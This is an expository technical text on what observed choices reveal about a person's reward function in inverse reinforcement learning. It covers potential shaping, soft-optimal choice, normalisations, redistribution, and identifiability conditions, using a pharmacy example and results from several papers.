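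State-only rewards allow much less shaping, because the added term must be the same for every action in a state. In the medicine example, shaping adds 0.9Φ(M) − Φ(N) for paying and 0.9Φ(N) − Φ(N) for waiting. These are equal only if Φ(M) = Φ(N), so the potential must be constant. A constant potential k adds (γ − 1)k to every reward. With k = 10, it subtracts 1 from each reward, so a reward of 1 with the medicine and 0 without it becomes 0 with it and −1 without it. An observer who is sure that the reward is state-only can tell that it doesn't depend on waiting, but still can't tell whether the person enjoys having medicine or suffers from lacking it.

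Skalse and colleagues note that in a discounted environment without terminal states, constant potentials are always available, and whether any others are depends on how the environment's states are connected. For example, if night follows day whatever a person does, a potential that depends only on the time of day adds the same amount for every action. It can therefore move reward between day and night while keeping the reward function state-only.

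### Shaping and noisy choice

The proof needs another step for a soft-optimal agent, which doesn't simply maximise total reward. Skalse and colleagues show that shaping lowers this agent's action values in each state by Φ(s), just as it does for an agent that always picks the best action. If every Q in the next state falls by Φ(s'), that state's value, λ ln Σ exp(Q/λ), also falls by Φ(s'). Once discounted, this drop offsets the γΦ(s') that shaping adds to the reward. Softmax probabilities depend only on differences between action values in the same state, so shaping doesn't change them. By contrast, raising the penalty for waiting from 0.9 to 5 would make a soft-optimal agent wait less often, even though it doesn't change which actions are best.

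*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) restates the result with the averaged version of shaping, so that the reward remains a function of the state and action when outcomes are uncertain. It starts with the logarithm of each action's probability as the reward, which requires no theory of the person's motives. With a noise scale of 1, the value of every state under this reward is ln Σ π(a|s) = ln 1 = 0, so the softmax formula returns the observed probabilities. Shaping this reward generates all the other state-action rewards that fit the behaviour.

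The top row below gives the log-probabilities for the person who pays 81% of the time, takes 9% of the time and waits 10% of the time. The bottom row adds potentials of −9 in N and −10 in M.

| Reward | Pay in N | Take in N | Wait in N | Carry on in M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | −0.21 | −2.41 | −2.30 | 0 |
| Log-probabilities after shaping | −0.21 | −2.41 | −1.40 | 1 |

Each entry for N in the top row is 0.21 lower than the advantage calculated earlier for this person, because the soft value of a state is higher than the value of its best action. According to the top row, the person gets nothing from having medicine and dislikes waiting almost as much as stealing. According to the bottom row, they value the medicine and dislike waiting much less than stealing. Both rewards predict the same frequencies, and in both, the reward for paying is 2.20 higher than the reward for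 taking.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) uses log-probabilities as rewards in fixed-length tasks whose states and actions may be continuous. It compares fitting action probabilities directly to the data by maximum likelihood with a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward under which the expert's behaviour comes closest to optimal. The two procedures are equivalent, even on a finite sample, if the candidate rewards are the scaled logarithms of the candidate policies. The learned reward then records how the expert tends to act, expressed as scaled log-probabilities.

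The 2025 paper proves that, with the transition probabilities and discount factor held fixed, every reward that fits the behaviour gives the same difference in value between any two policies. Someone who wants to know how much worse it would be for the person to wait a week before each purchase can therefore use the log-probabilities as the reward, without knowing what the person likes. The choice of reward matters when the transition probabilities or discount factor change, or when someone wants to interpret individual entries, such as taking the −2.30 for waiting as a measure of impatience.

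## What choices reveal about rewards on actions and on transitions

The behaviour of a person who always takes the best action provides only inequalities between rewards. Suppose an observer sees someone in N pay every time, and wants to fit a state-action reward with a discount factor of 0.9. Paying is a best action if its action value is at least as high as the values of taking and waiting. Taking leads to M just as paying does, so the comparison with taking reduces to

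r(N,pay) ≥ r(N,take).

Waiting leaves the person in N, where they will pay at the next step. Working out the action values turns the comparison with waiting into

0.1 r(N,pay) + 0.9 r(M) ≥ r(N,wait).

Any four rewards that satisfy these two inequalities fit the behaviour.

Paying and taking could even be equally good, because someone indifferent between them might still pay every time. Skalse and colleagues exclude this by assuming that the person takes each of the best actions at least some of the time, so an action they never take must be worse. They admit that this is a strong assumption, but argue that it does little harm if it is false and the aim is only to compute a good policy, since the learned reward will not make an inferior action look best. A false assumption does more harm if the aim is to find out what the person values, because the observer may mistake a habit for a preference.

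### A reward for every value function

A soft-optimal chooser provides equations instead of inequalities. Such a person's value function is V(s) = λ ln Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ), so taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

λ ln π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

Writing Q as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and rearranging, gives

r(s,a) = λ ln π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s').

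An observer can estimate the action probabilities and the transition probabilities by counting. If they also knew the value function V, they could calculate every reward. But Cao and colleagues prove that the behaviour contains no information about V. For any function v of the state, exactly one state-action reward produces the observed behaviour and has v as its value function.

To prove this, choose any v and use the formula to define r. The value function V of an agent with this reward must satisfy

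V(s) = λ ln Σ exp([r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s')]/λ).

If V = v, the definition of r makes each square bracket equal to λ ln π(a|s) + v(s), so the right-hand side becomes v(s) + λ ln Σ π(a|s). The probabilities sum to one, so the second term is zero and v solves the equation.

The only solution is v. Suppose another solution exceeded v in some states, and let G be the largest excess. The right-hand side depends on the solution only through the next state's value, which is multiplied by γ, so the excess can raise any state's value by at most γG. Then G ≤ γG, which is impossible if G is positive and γ is below 1. The same argument rules out a solution that is lower than v in any state. The agent's value function is therefore v, its action values are λ ln π(a|s) + v(s), and applying the softmax formula to these gives the observed probabilities.

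These are the same rewards that shaping generates from the log-probabilities, with v equal to minus the potential. In the theorem, the free function v is the value the person places on being in each state, counting everything that follows. The observer does not know this value.

With n states and k actions in each, a state-action reward has nk unknown values. The probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy has only n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves nk − n(k − 1) = n free values, one for each state. In the medicine example, these are v(N) and v(M).

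Cao and colleagues tested this on a randomly generated problem with ten states and five actions, where there are 50 unknown rewards and the policy supplies 40 independent numbers. They gave an optimisation program the exact policy and transition probabilities, so there was no sampling error, and ran it from six random starting points. The fitted rewards reproduced the policy's action probabilities with errors of around 0.0001, but they did not match the true reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour have since extended results of this kind to continuous states and actions.

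### Equal ends and unequal ends

For the person who pays 81% of the time, takes 9% of the time and waits 10% of the time, the formula gives:

- r(N,pay) = −0.21 + v(N) − 0.9v(M)
- r(N,take) = −2.41 + v(N) − 0.9v(M)
- r(N,wait) = −2.30 + 0.1v(N)
- r(M) = 0.1v(M)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes both unknown values:

r(N,pay) − r(N,take) = ln 9 ≈ 2.20.

Every state-action reward that fits this person's choices gives paying a higher reward than taking by this amount. The observer only needs to know that paying and taking have the same effects, and to measure rewards in units of the noise in the person's choices. They don't need to know how much the person values the medicine, or even the person's discount factor.

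Subtracting the third line from the first gives

r(N,pay) − r(N,wait) = ln 8.1 − 0.9[v(M) − v(N)], where ln 8.1 ≈ 2.09.

The gap in value between M and N is unknown and can be any number. Here are the differences in reward for four possible gaps.

| v(M) − v(N) | Pay minus take | Pay minus wait |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.20 | 2.99 |
| 0 | 2.20 | 2.09 |
| 2.32 | 2.20 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.20 | −2.41 |

A person with a gap of 0 and a person with a gap of 5 make the same choices in this pharmacy, but for different reasons. The first pays because they like paying better than waiting, regardless of the medicine. The second would much rather wait than pay, but pays to get the medicine.

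The general rule, for two actions a and b in the same state, is

r(s,a) − r(s,b) = λ ln [π(a|s)/π(b|s)] − γ Σ [P(s'|s,a) − P(s'|s,b)] v(s').

The sum is zero for every v if the two actions have the same effects. Choices therefore reveal how much someone prefers one means to another when both lead to the same end. When the ends differ, the observer sees only a total, and a liking for the means can produce the same total as a liking for the end. The 2.20 also reflects the money that the state descriptions omit, and the effect of that money is opposite to that of guilt or fear.

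After 1,000 choices in N, the estimate of ln 9 has a standard error of about 0.11, and more choices would shrink it further. The estimate of ln 8.1 improves in the same way, but the observer still can't tell whether the person would rather pay or wait, because no number of choices narrows down the difference between v(M) and v(N).

If two actions have nearly the same effects, a rough idea of the person's values is enough to estimate the difference in reward between them. Suppose that taking fails one time in 20 and the choice frequencies are as before. The difference in reward between paying and taking is then 2.20 − 0.045[v(M) − v(N)]. An observer who is confident that v(M) − v(N) is between 0 and 10 can conclude that the difference in reward is between 1.75 and 2.20. For paying and waiting, the same observer can only conclude that it is between −6.91 and 2.09.

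### Fixing the reward of a reference action

Economists usually remove the freedom by assuming that they know the reward of one action in each state, which supplies exactly the n missing numbers. Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that this is enough, and Kang restates their proof for soft-optimal choosers. Call the reference action in state s a₀, and suppose that its reward is zero. The formula for r(s,a₀) then becomes

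V(s) = −λ ln π(a₀|s) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a₀) V(s').

This equation has the same form as the one for the value of always taking the reference action, with −λ ln π(a₀|s) as the reward. The observer knows everything in it except V, and it has exactly one solution, so they can solve for V and then calculate the rewards of all the other actions.

Waiting looks like a natural reference action in N, since it means doing nothing. If its reward is zero, V(N) = 2.30 + 0.9V(N), so V(N) is 23.0. M's only action is carrying on, so the observer must also assume a reward for that. Here are the results for three assumptions.

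| Assumed reward in M | Pay in N | Take in N | Wait in N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.8 | 20.6 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 0.3 | −1.9 | 0 |
| 3 | −4.2 | −6.4 | 0 |

Setting both reference rewards to zero means that a person is no better off at each step with the medicine than without it. Since the person still leaves N 90% of the time, the calculation gives very large positive rewards for paying and stealing. If the reward in M is 3, the person dislikes both actions but accepts them to get the medicine. The difference between the rewards for paying and stealing is 2.2 in every row.

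Kang calls the reference action assumption "a *normalization*, not a restriction", because some reward that satisfies it can explain any behaviour. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous", because if it is wrong, the estimated rewards are wrong even though the model fits the behaviour perfectly. The two statements are compatible, but the second matters more for learning what a person values. Because every policy fits, observing the person in the same environment cannot reveal that the reference reward was badly chosen.

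The assumption is more convincing when evidence from outside the behaviour supports it. In Rust's well-known model of when to replace a bus engine, the reference action is replacing it, and the model includes the cost of a new engine. An observer could presumably check that cost against an invoice, but would have no similar record of how it feels to wait another day without medicine.

Using a reference action can also magnify sampling error. Waiting leaves the person in N, so the calculation adds up the log-probability of waiting over all future steps, which multiplies any error in it by 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. With 1,000 choices, the estimated reward for paying has a standard error of about 1, roughly nine times the standard error of the estimated difference in reward between paying and taking. The error is larger if people rarely choose the reference action.

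### Other normalisations

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* generalises the idea. Instead of fixing the reward of one action, the observer fixes a weighted average of the rewards in each state:

Σ μ(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s).

The observer chooses the weights μ, which sum to one in each state, and the averages g. Putting all the weight on one action makes it the reference action, which can differ between states. The paper proves that each choice of μ and g determines exactly one reward. To find it, the observer subtracts g(s) from the log-probabilities, treats the result as a reward, and calculates the action values Q for a hypothetical person who chooses actions in the proportions μ. The reward is then r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Σ μ(b|s)Q(s,b) + g(s).

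With equal weights and averages of zero, the medicine example gives rewards of 2.13 for paying, −0.06 for taking, −2.07 for waiting and 0 for having the medicine. These rewards would describe someone who strongly likes paying, hardly minds stealing and strongly dislikes waiting. The convention treats no action as special, but it assumes that the options are as good on average in one state as in another, which is odd when one state is needing medicine and another is having it.

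The paper's most promising option is to choose μ and g from data rather than by convention. Suppose that a hospital has records of how patients in each condition fared under standard care, and that the doctors' reward for a treatment is its expected outcome. The average outcome in each condition then equals the average reward under the doctors' usual choices, so the observer can use those choices as μ and the recorded averages as g. This works only if the doctors care solely about the recorded outcome and not, for example, about their own effort. The observer must also convert the outcomes into units of the noise in the doctors' choices.

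Many economic studies instead restrict the reward to a formula with a few unknown weights, such as one for money and one for hours of waiting. Rawat and Rust explain that this can work if there are fewer weights than observed numbers. The assumption about the person is then that they care only about what the formula includes.

Some methods make this kind of assumption implicitly. One common approach assumes that the probability of a whole record of behaviour increases exponentially with its total reward. Cao and colleagues argue that this is analogous to assuming that the value function is the same in every state, which makes the demonstrator short-sighted. In the pharmacy example, a constant value function corresponds to the gap of 0 in the earlier table, where the medicine does not affect the decision to pay.

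### A second discount rate or a second environment

Behaviour under different conditions can supply the missing information. Suppose a second person has the same rewards as the first but a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9, so they care much less about the future. The two explanations of the first person's behaviour then predict different behaviour for the second.

| Gap in value between M and N for the first person | Second person pays | Takes | Waits |
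|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 9% | 10% |
| 5 | 42% | 5% | 53% |

If the first person pays because they like paying, a more impatient person with the same tastes will behave the same way. If the first person pays to get the medicine, the impatient person will put it off more often, because the cost is immediate and most of the benefit comes later. An observer who sees the impatient person wait 53% of the time can therefore reject the explanation that the first person likes paying.

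Cao and colleagues prove the general result by applying the formula for r(s,a) to both people, each with their own policy and value function. Since the rewards are the same, the observer can set the two expressions equal for every state and action, which gives nk equations in 2n unknown values. If these equations determine either person's value function up to a constant, they also determine the reward up to a constant. Behaviour cannot reveal the reward more precisely than this, because adding the same amount to every reward never changes behaviour.

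The equations do so under a condition that Cao and colleagues call value-distinguishing. Let γ₁ and P₁ be the discount factor and transition probabilities for one person, and γ₂ and P₂ those for the other. Consider all pairs of functions w₁ and w₂ that satisfy

w₁(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s'|s,a) w₁(s') = w₂(s) − γ₂ Σ P₂(s'|s,a) w₂(s') for every state and action.

In every such pair, at least one function must be constant. Otherwise the observer could add w₁ to one value function and w₂ to the other and get a different reward that fits both people equally well.

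The medicine example meets the condition for any two different discount factors. The condition fails if actions don't affect what happens next. If night follows day whatever people do, comparing patient and impatient people won't show whether they prefer the night, because its value never affects a choice. Cao and colleagues also show that two discount factors are always enough for a class of problems related to Kalman's, in which the state and action are single numbers, the state shifts in proportion to the action, and the reward is quadratic.

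Cao and colleagues then repeated their ten-state test using two policies, one for a discount factor of 0.95 and one for 0.25. From the same six starting points, the program consistently found the true reward up to a constant. The remaining errors were about a tenth as large as before, and they attribute them to the optimisation program.

Even when the condition is met, the estimate is too imprecise to use in practice if the two situations are nearly alike. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 and 1,000 choices from each person, the estimated gap in value between M and N has a standard error of about 0.3, which is small beside a gap of 5. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the standard error is about 13, more than twice the gap.

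The method assumes that the two people have the same rewards and differ only in their discount factors, which the observer knows. Actions with the same effects partly test whether the rewards are the same. If they are, both people must prefer paying to taking by the same amount, whatever their discount factors, so both must pay nine times as often as they take. If the second person pays only twice as often as they take, no single reward function fits them both. Two people could pass this test and still have different rewards, because they could agree about stealing but differ in how much they want the medicine.

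Observing the same person in a second environment avoids comparing different people. For example, the pharmacy might start running out of stock half the time, so that paying and taking each succeed only half the time. In the medicine example, this change is also enough to identify the reward up to a constant. The observer must assume that the person's rewards stay the same and that the person knows how the pharmacy has changed. Someone who hasn't heard about the shortage will act as before, and the observer may wrongly infer that they enjoy the act of paying.

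A deadline can help in a similar way, because it changes how much of the future remains. Suppose the person knows this is their last choice and doesn't care whether they end up with the medicine. Their odds of paying rather than waiting now depend only on the immediate rewards. Someone who likes paying will still pay 81% of the time, while the person with a gap of 5 will pay only 8% of the time. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour before a known deadline can identify the reward up to a constant, provided that the rewards don't change as the deadline approaches and the observer knows what each final state is worth to the person. The person must also be able to reach every state in time, and different sequences of actions must divide the time between states in sufficiently different ways. In the medicine example, a record of the last two choices is enough.

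### Rewards that depend on the result

The argument from a second environment also assumes that r(s,a) stays the same when the transition probabilities change. This assumption fails for someone who has a transition reward, r(s,a,s'), and so cares how an action turns out. Their r(s,a) is an average of r(s,a,s') over the possible next states, weighted by the transition probabilities. Choices reveal less about r(s,a,s') than about r(s,a).

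Redistribution over next states, which changes a transition reward without changing its averages, has an exact definition. It turns r₁ into r₂ if

Σ P(s'|s,a) r₁(s,a,s') = Σ P(s'|s,a) r₂(s,a,s') for every state and action.

The reward for an impossible transition can change by any amount, since its probability is zero.

Skalse and colleagues use this to describe exactly what an observer can learn. Data identify a reward *up to* a type of change if, however much data there is, every reward that fits differs from the true one only by a change of that type. Even exact action values identify a transition reward only up to redistribution. The proof rearranges the definition of Q:

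Σ P(s'|s,a) r(s,a,s') = Q(s,a) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s').

Since V can be calculated from Q, the action values determine the left-hand side, which is the average reward for each state and action. The averages also determine the action values. Two rewards therefore give the same action values exactly when they have the same averages.

Choices contain less information than action values. Skalse and colleagues prove that a soft-optimal policy identifies a transition reward up to redistribution and potential shaping. A softmax policy stays the same only if every action value in a state shifts by the same amount B(s). By the equation above, such shifts change the average rewards by B(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) B(s'), which is the effect of shaping with the potential −B. Any other difference between two rewards with the same policy leaves these averages unchanged, so it is a redistribution. The same result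 holds for someone who chooses noisily now but plans as if their later choices will be optimal.

With ten states and five actions, a transition reward has 500 unknown values, but the policy still supplies only 40 numbers, which leaves 460 values free. Shaping accounts for only 10 of these, and redistribution accounts for the other 450.

A gamble on a fair coin shows what this means for a person's motives. Suppose a person can play once or decline, declining has a reward of 3, and nothing else follows. Three people might play for different reasons. The first likes to win, and gets a reward of 10 for playing and winning and 0 for playing and losing. The second likes to lose, and gets 0 for winning and 10 for losing. The third likes to play but doesn't care about the result, and gets 5 either way. All three have an average reward of 5 for playing, so with a noise scale of 1 they each play 88%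 of the time. An observer can't tell from their choices which person they are watching, however many fair coin tosses they see.

Redistribution also limits what an observer can conclude from actions with the same effects. Suppose the person can bet on a coin toss or on a die showing an even number, with the same prizes and the same chances, and chooses the coin nine times as often. Their average reward for the coin must be 2.20 higher. But they might like tossing coins, like winning with a coin, or mind losing less when they use one. The observer can infer that the person prefers the coin, but not whether that preference depends on the outcome.

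A biased coin would let us tell the three gamblers apart, as the camera did with the three people in the pharmacy. If a player wins 80% of the time, the person who likes winning plays 99% of the time, the one who likes playing plays 88% of the time, and the one who likes losing plays 27% of the time.

### Comparing short records of behaviour

Researchers also ask people which of two records of behaviour is better. Each record shows what actually happened, so people can judge winning and losing separately.

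Skalse and colleagues analyse comparisons of *trajectory fragments*, which are short stretches of behaviour such as "in N, pays, ends in M". The model adds up the discounted reward G within each fragment. With a noise scale of 1, the person prefers the first of two fragments with probability

exp(G₁)/[exp(G₁) + exp(G₂)].

Under this model, comparisons of all possible fragments determine the reward for every possible transition exactly, leaving no ambiguity from redistribution or shaping. The proof uses an empty fragment, which is a single state with no transitions and therefore has a total reward of zero. If p is the probability that the person prefers a fragment with a single transition to the empty one, the reward for that transition is ln [p/(1 − p)].

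The three gamblers are now easy to tell apart. When each is shown a record of playing and winning and another of playing and losing, the one with (10,0) almost always prefers the win, the one with (0,10) almost always prefers the loss, and the one with (5,5) picks each record half the time.

The result depends on strong assumptions, including unlimited data. Someone with a reward of 10 for winning would prefer the empty fragment to a win only about once in 22,000 comparisons, so a realistic study would show that the reward is large but not how large. It is also unclear what people would imagine when asked to compare winning a gamble with the empty fragment, in which nothing has happened. Without the empty fragment, comparisons of single transitions would still determine the differences between rewards, leaving unknown only a constant added to all of them.

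The noise must also have exactly the assumed form, because the size of each reward is inferred from how often people contradict themselves. Someone who always prefers the better fragment reveals only how they rank the fragments. Suppose declining the one-off gamble is now worth 0. A person with rewards of (10,−6) and a person with (10,−20) both rank winning above declining and declining above losing, so without noise they give identical answers. But on a fair coin, the first should play, for an average reward of 2, and the second should decline, because playing averages −5. Skalse and colleagues point out that, oddly, a perfectly consistent judge gives less information than one who makes mistakes in the assumed way.

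Comparing complete records instead of fragments brings back some of the ambiguity. If every record begins in a possible starting state and continues indefinitely, noisy comparisons identify the reward only up to shaping, with a potential that is the same in all starting states. They also provide no information about transitions that appear in no record. An observer can still tell that a person prefers records in which they win. But if the person's life continues after the gamble, the observer can't tell whether the reward comes from winning or from being a winner afterwards.

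The result for fragments also assumes that people count only the reward inside a fragment and ignore what would happen next. Take the person for whom M is worth 5 more than N, and who would rather wait than pay if the medicine were not at stake. Under the model, they should prefer one step of paying to one step of waiting only 8% of the time. But paying ends with the medicine in hand, and they may naturally take that into account. If they add the discounted value of the state in which each fragment ends, they will prefer paying 89% of the time. An analyst applying the model to these answers would conclude that paying is in itself better than waiting by 2.09. This is the same ln 8.1 that the person's choices gave, and it again combines the reward for the action with the value of the state it leads to.

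## What choices reveal about rewards that depend only on states

A state-action reward can explain any pattern of choices, because the observer is free to pick the value of every state. Assuming a state-only reward removes most of that freedom. The choices may then fit no state-only reward, but if they do fit one, they often determine it up to a constant.

Ng and Russell made this assumption about an agent that always takes the best action. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* they characterised every state-only reward under which the observed policy is optimal. Write r for the list of rewards, P₁ for the table of transition probabilities under the observed actions, with one row per state, and P_a for the same table if the agent took action a everywhere. The values satisfy V = r + γP₁V, so V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹r, where I is the identity matrix. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*,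 a set of lecture slides, derives the next step. The reward in the current state is the same whatever the agent does there, so it drops out of the comparison between actions. The observed action is best if it leads to at least as much expected value as any other, or P₁V ≥ P_aV. Substituting for V gives

(P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every action a,

with one inequality for each state.

Any constant reward, including zero everywhere, qualifies because it makes the left-hand side zero. According to a blog post also called *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell noted that requiring the observed policy to be the *only* optimal one excludes zero but not rewards arbitrarily close to it. This is because a reward that satisfies the inequalities strictly still does so when multiplied by any positive number, however small.

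For someone who always pays for their medicine, paying must be at least as good as waiting. This requires only r(M) ≥ r(N), which holds if they like having the medicine at all. Paying must also be at least as good as taking the medicine without paying, but these two actions tie under every state-only reward, so the condition reduces to 0 ≥ 0. If the observer tries to rule out the zero reward by requiring paying to be the only best action, the condition becomes 0 > 0, which no state-only reward can satisfy.

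### One value function for every choice

Choice frequencies allow a much stricter test. As the previous section showed, each value function v gives exactly one state-action reward that fits a soft-optimal chooser:

r(s,a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s').

For this reward to be state-only, the right-hand side must be the same for every action in a state. Setting it equal for actions a and b cancels v(s) and leaves

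λ ln [π(a|s)/π(b|s)] = γ Σ [P(s'|s,a) − P(s'|s,b)] v(s').

Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward fits a person's behaviour if and only if a single function v, which gives each state a value, meets the following condition in every state and for every pair of actions a and b. The strength of the person's preference for a over b must equal how much better, according to v, the states that a leads to are than the states that b leads to. This is because a person who cares only about states has no other reason to prefer one action to another.

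With ten states and five actions, comparing the other four actions with a reference action in each state gives 40 equations. The equations have ten unknown values, but only nine independent differences between them matter, because adding a constant to v doesn't change the right-hand sides. State-only rewards can therefore produce only a small fraction of the possible policies, and a policy picked at random would almost certainly fail the test.

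The person in the medicine example fails the test on a single equation. Paying and taking have the same effects, so the right-hand side is zero for every v, while the left-hand side is ln 9, or about 2.20. Changing the discount factor or the noise scale doesn't make the two sides equal. Sampling error is also an unlikely explanation, since after 1,000 choices the estimate of 2.20 is about 20 standard errors from zero.

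The test can also catch a concern with actions whose effects differ. Suppose again that taking fails one time in five and leaves the person in N. The equations become

- ln [π(pay)/π(take)] = 0.18[v(M) − v(N)]
- ln [π(pay)/π(wait)] = 0.9[v(M) − v(N)].

The second right-hand side is five times the first, so the odds of paying rather than waiting must be the fifth power of the odds of paying rather than taking. If someone cares only about having medicine and pays 1.5 times as often as they take, they must pay about 7.6 (1.5⁵) times as often as they wait. For the person who pays 81% of the time, takes 9% and waits 10%, the first equation makes M worth 12.2 more than N, but the second makes it worth only 2.32 more.

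Failing the test does not prove that the person cares about means, because the test also assumes that the observer knows what the person expects each action to do. Someone who believes that theft never works would expect the same result from theft as from delay, and would choose the two equally often. This person comes close to doing so, since 90 thefts and 100 delays in 1,000 choices differ by less than one standard error. The belief would be hard to maintain after dozens of successful thefts, but an observer could not rule it out so easily from a record with few thefts.

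Passing the test proves even less. Suppose the observer groups paying and taking together as "getting" the medicine, which the person does 90% of the time. This leaves one equation, ln 9 = 0.9[v(M) − v(N)], which is solved when M is worth 2.44 more than N. The corresponding state-only reward is about 2.55 higher per step with the medicine than without it. But a person who places no value on the medicine and prefers getting things to waiting, by 2.20, would make the same choices. The test can therefore rule out a state-only reward but not the state-action rewards that fit equally well.

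### When only one state-only reward fits

Once some v solves the equations, the observer needs to know whether another v would. Adding a function κ to v preserves the solution exactly when

Σ P(s'|s,a) κ(s') = Σ P(s'|s,b) κ(s') for every state s and all actions a and b.

In words, no choice the person could make anywhere affects the expected value of κ at the next step. Constant functions always have this property. Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward, if one fits, is identified up to a constant if and only if no other functions have it. In matrix notation, with a₀ as a reference action, the condition is

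⋂ₐ ker(P_a − P_a₀) = {constant functions},

where the kernel, ker, is the set of functions that a matrix turns into zero.

If a non-constant κ does have the property, the reward is ambiguous. Replacing v with v + κ changes the reward in state s by κ(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a)κ(s'). This change is at least (1 − γ) times the maximum of κ in the state where κ is highest, and at most (1 − γ) times the minimum in the state where κ is lowest. The two rewards therefore differ by more than a constant.

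The condition involves only the transition probabilities, so an observer who knows the environment can check it before watching anyone. In the pharmacy, paying leads to M and waiting leads to N, so κ must be equal in the two states. Therefore, 2.55 in the lumped version is the only answer compatible with a state-only reward. The data could not have contradicted the state-only assumption, because with one equation and one unknown difference, the assumption was bound to fit.

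### Linked states

Checking the kernels of many large matrices gives little insight into why an environment passes or fails. Fu and colleagues had earlier proposed a condition, called decomposability, that one can check by drawing arrows between states. Two states are *linked* if the person can reach both in one step from some common state, or if a chain of such links connects them. An environment is decomposable if all its states are linked to one another.

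In a deterministic environment, this is exactly what the observer needs. If one action leads from s to x and another leads from s to y, then κ(x) must equal κ(y). This equality links x and y, and if such links connect all the states, κ is constant.

The condition fails if day and night strictly alternate. Suppose a person decides each day whether to spend the coming night at home or at a club, and each night whether to spend the coming day at home or in the park. The two night states are linked, and so are the two day states, but no day state is linked to a night state. The two rewards below use a discount factor of 0.9.

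| Home by day | Park by day | Home by night | Club by night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 9 | 10 | −10 | −8 |

The second row adds 9 to the reward for each day state and subtracts 10 from the reward for each night state. This is potential shaping with a potential of 0 by day and 10 by night. It adds 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 to each step from day to night and 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 to each step from night to day, whatever the person does. With a noise scale of 1, both rewards therefore predict that the person chooses the club on 86% of nights and the park on 71% of days, even though the first row describes someone who looks forward to the club more than to anything else and the second describes someone who dreads every night, including those at the club.

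The choices still show that the club is worth 2 more than home by night and that the park is worth 1 more than home by day. They don't show how day compares with night, because the person never chooses between them. If the person could sometimes take a westbound flight and have a second day instead of a night, their willingness to fly would be enough to show how they value one compared with the other.

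Cao and colleagues describe the failing environments more generally. Such an environment has two sets of states, S₀ and S₁, where S₁ doesn't contain every state, every step from S₀ leads into S₁, and every step into S₁ comes from S₀. They find "decomposable" an unfortunate name for environments that *cannot* be split this way, and call them *reward-decomposable* instead. Kang also spells out that every state must be reachable from some state in one step. If the person starts in a state and can never return to it, their choices can't reveal the reward for being there.

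### Repairing the condition

When outcomes are uncertain, linking all the states is still necessary but no longer enough. Fu and colleagues derive that the change in reward at s equals γ Σ P(s'|s,a)f(s') − f(s), where f is a function of the state, and conclude that f must be the same at every possible next state. But the equation requires only that the *average* of f over the next states be the same under every action. Cao and colleagues object that the original condition leaves the role of actions unclear. Their extreme example is an environment with only one action, which can lead to any state. Watching someone act there reveals nothing about their reward because they have no choices, even though all the states are linked.

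A patient who does have choices can pose the same difficulty. Suppose that waiting leaves them unwell, tablets make them stable, and an operation leaves them either recovered or worse, with equal probability. The last three states are permanent. All four are linked, because each can follow from being unwell. At a discount factor of 0.9, adding 1 per step to the reward for being recovered raises that state's value by 10, and subtracting 1 per step from the reward for being worse lowers that state's value by 10. The operation's expected value stays the same, and so does every choice. The observer can therefore learn how the patient rates the operation as a whole, but not how they rate each of its outcomes.

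Cao and colleagues correct the result by adding a premise. Linking is both necessary and sufficient if the environment is deterministic, or if each state offers as many linearly independent next-state distributions as it has possible next states. Distributions are linearly independent if none of them can be obtained by adding and subtracting multiples of the others. The unwell patient has four possible next states but only three distributions. A second operation that succeeds 80% of the time would add the fourth, and the patient's choices between the two operations would show how much they prefer being recovered to being worse.

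This premise is sufficient but stricter than necessary, because equations from different states can make up for one another. Fu and colleagues tested their method on random environments with 16 states and four actions. If each action can lead to any state, four distributions are too few to meet the premise with 16 possible next states. But the 16 states together supply 48 equations for the 15 unknown differences in κ, and random equations will almost always be enough to determine them. The true reward was 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere. The method recovered it up to a constant when restricted to state-only rewards, but returned a shaped advantage when the learned reward could also depend on the action.

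Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a different repair. They average the same equation over the actions that the optimal policy takes, which gives a single transition matrix P for the policy. They require P − I to have rank n − 1, meaning that all but one of its n rows are independent. They argue that under this condition f must approach a constant as the discount factor approaches 1, and that real environments are irregular enough to meet the condition easily.

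The rank condition and the condition of Cao and colleagues do not agree, and they disagree in both directions. If there is just one day state and one night state, then

P − I = [−1 1; 1 −1],

which has rank 1. With two states, that is the required rank, so the environment passes. But the reward is not identified, since adding 9 by day and subtracting 10 by night changes no choice.

Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states that fails their condition although all its states are linked. The person never leaves the two outer states, and moves from the middle one to each of the three states with probability one third. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method of this kind can recover the reward, but that depends on what the actions are. If the person chooses between going left, going right and staying, and each action always works, then κ must be equal in all three states and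 the reward is identified up to a constant. If instead there is one action with a random result, the matrix P is the same but the choices reveal nothing about the reward.

The error comes from averaging over actions. Before averaging, the change in reward must be the same for every action in a state, and this is the only restriction on f. Averaging leaves one equation per state, which *any* f satisfies for some change in reward. The condition of Cao and colleagues is the one to use because it keeps the actions separate, and Kang's restatement agrees with it. Under uncertainty, Kang requires completeness, which means that only constant functions have the same expected next value under every action.

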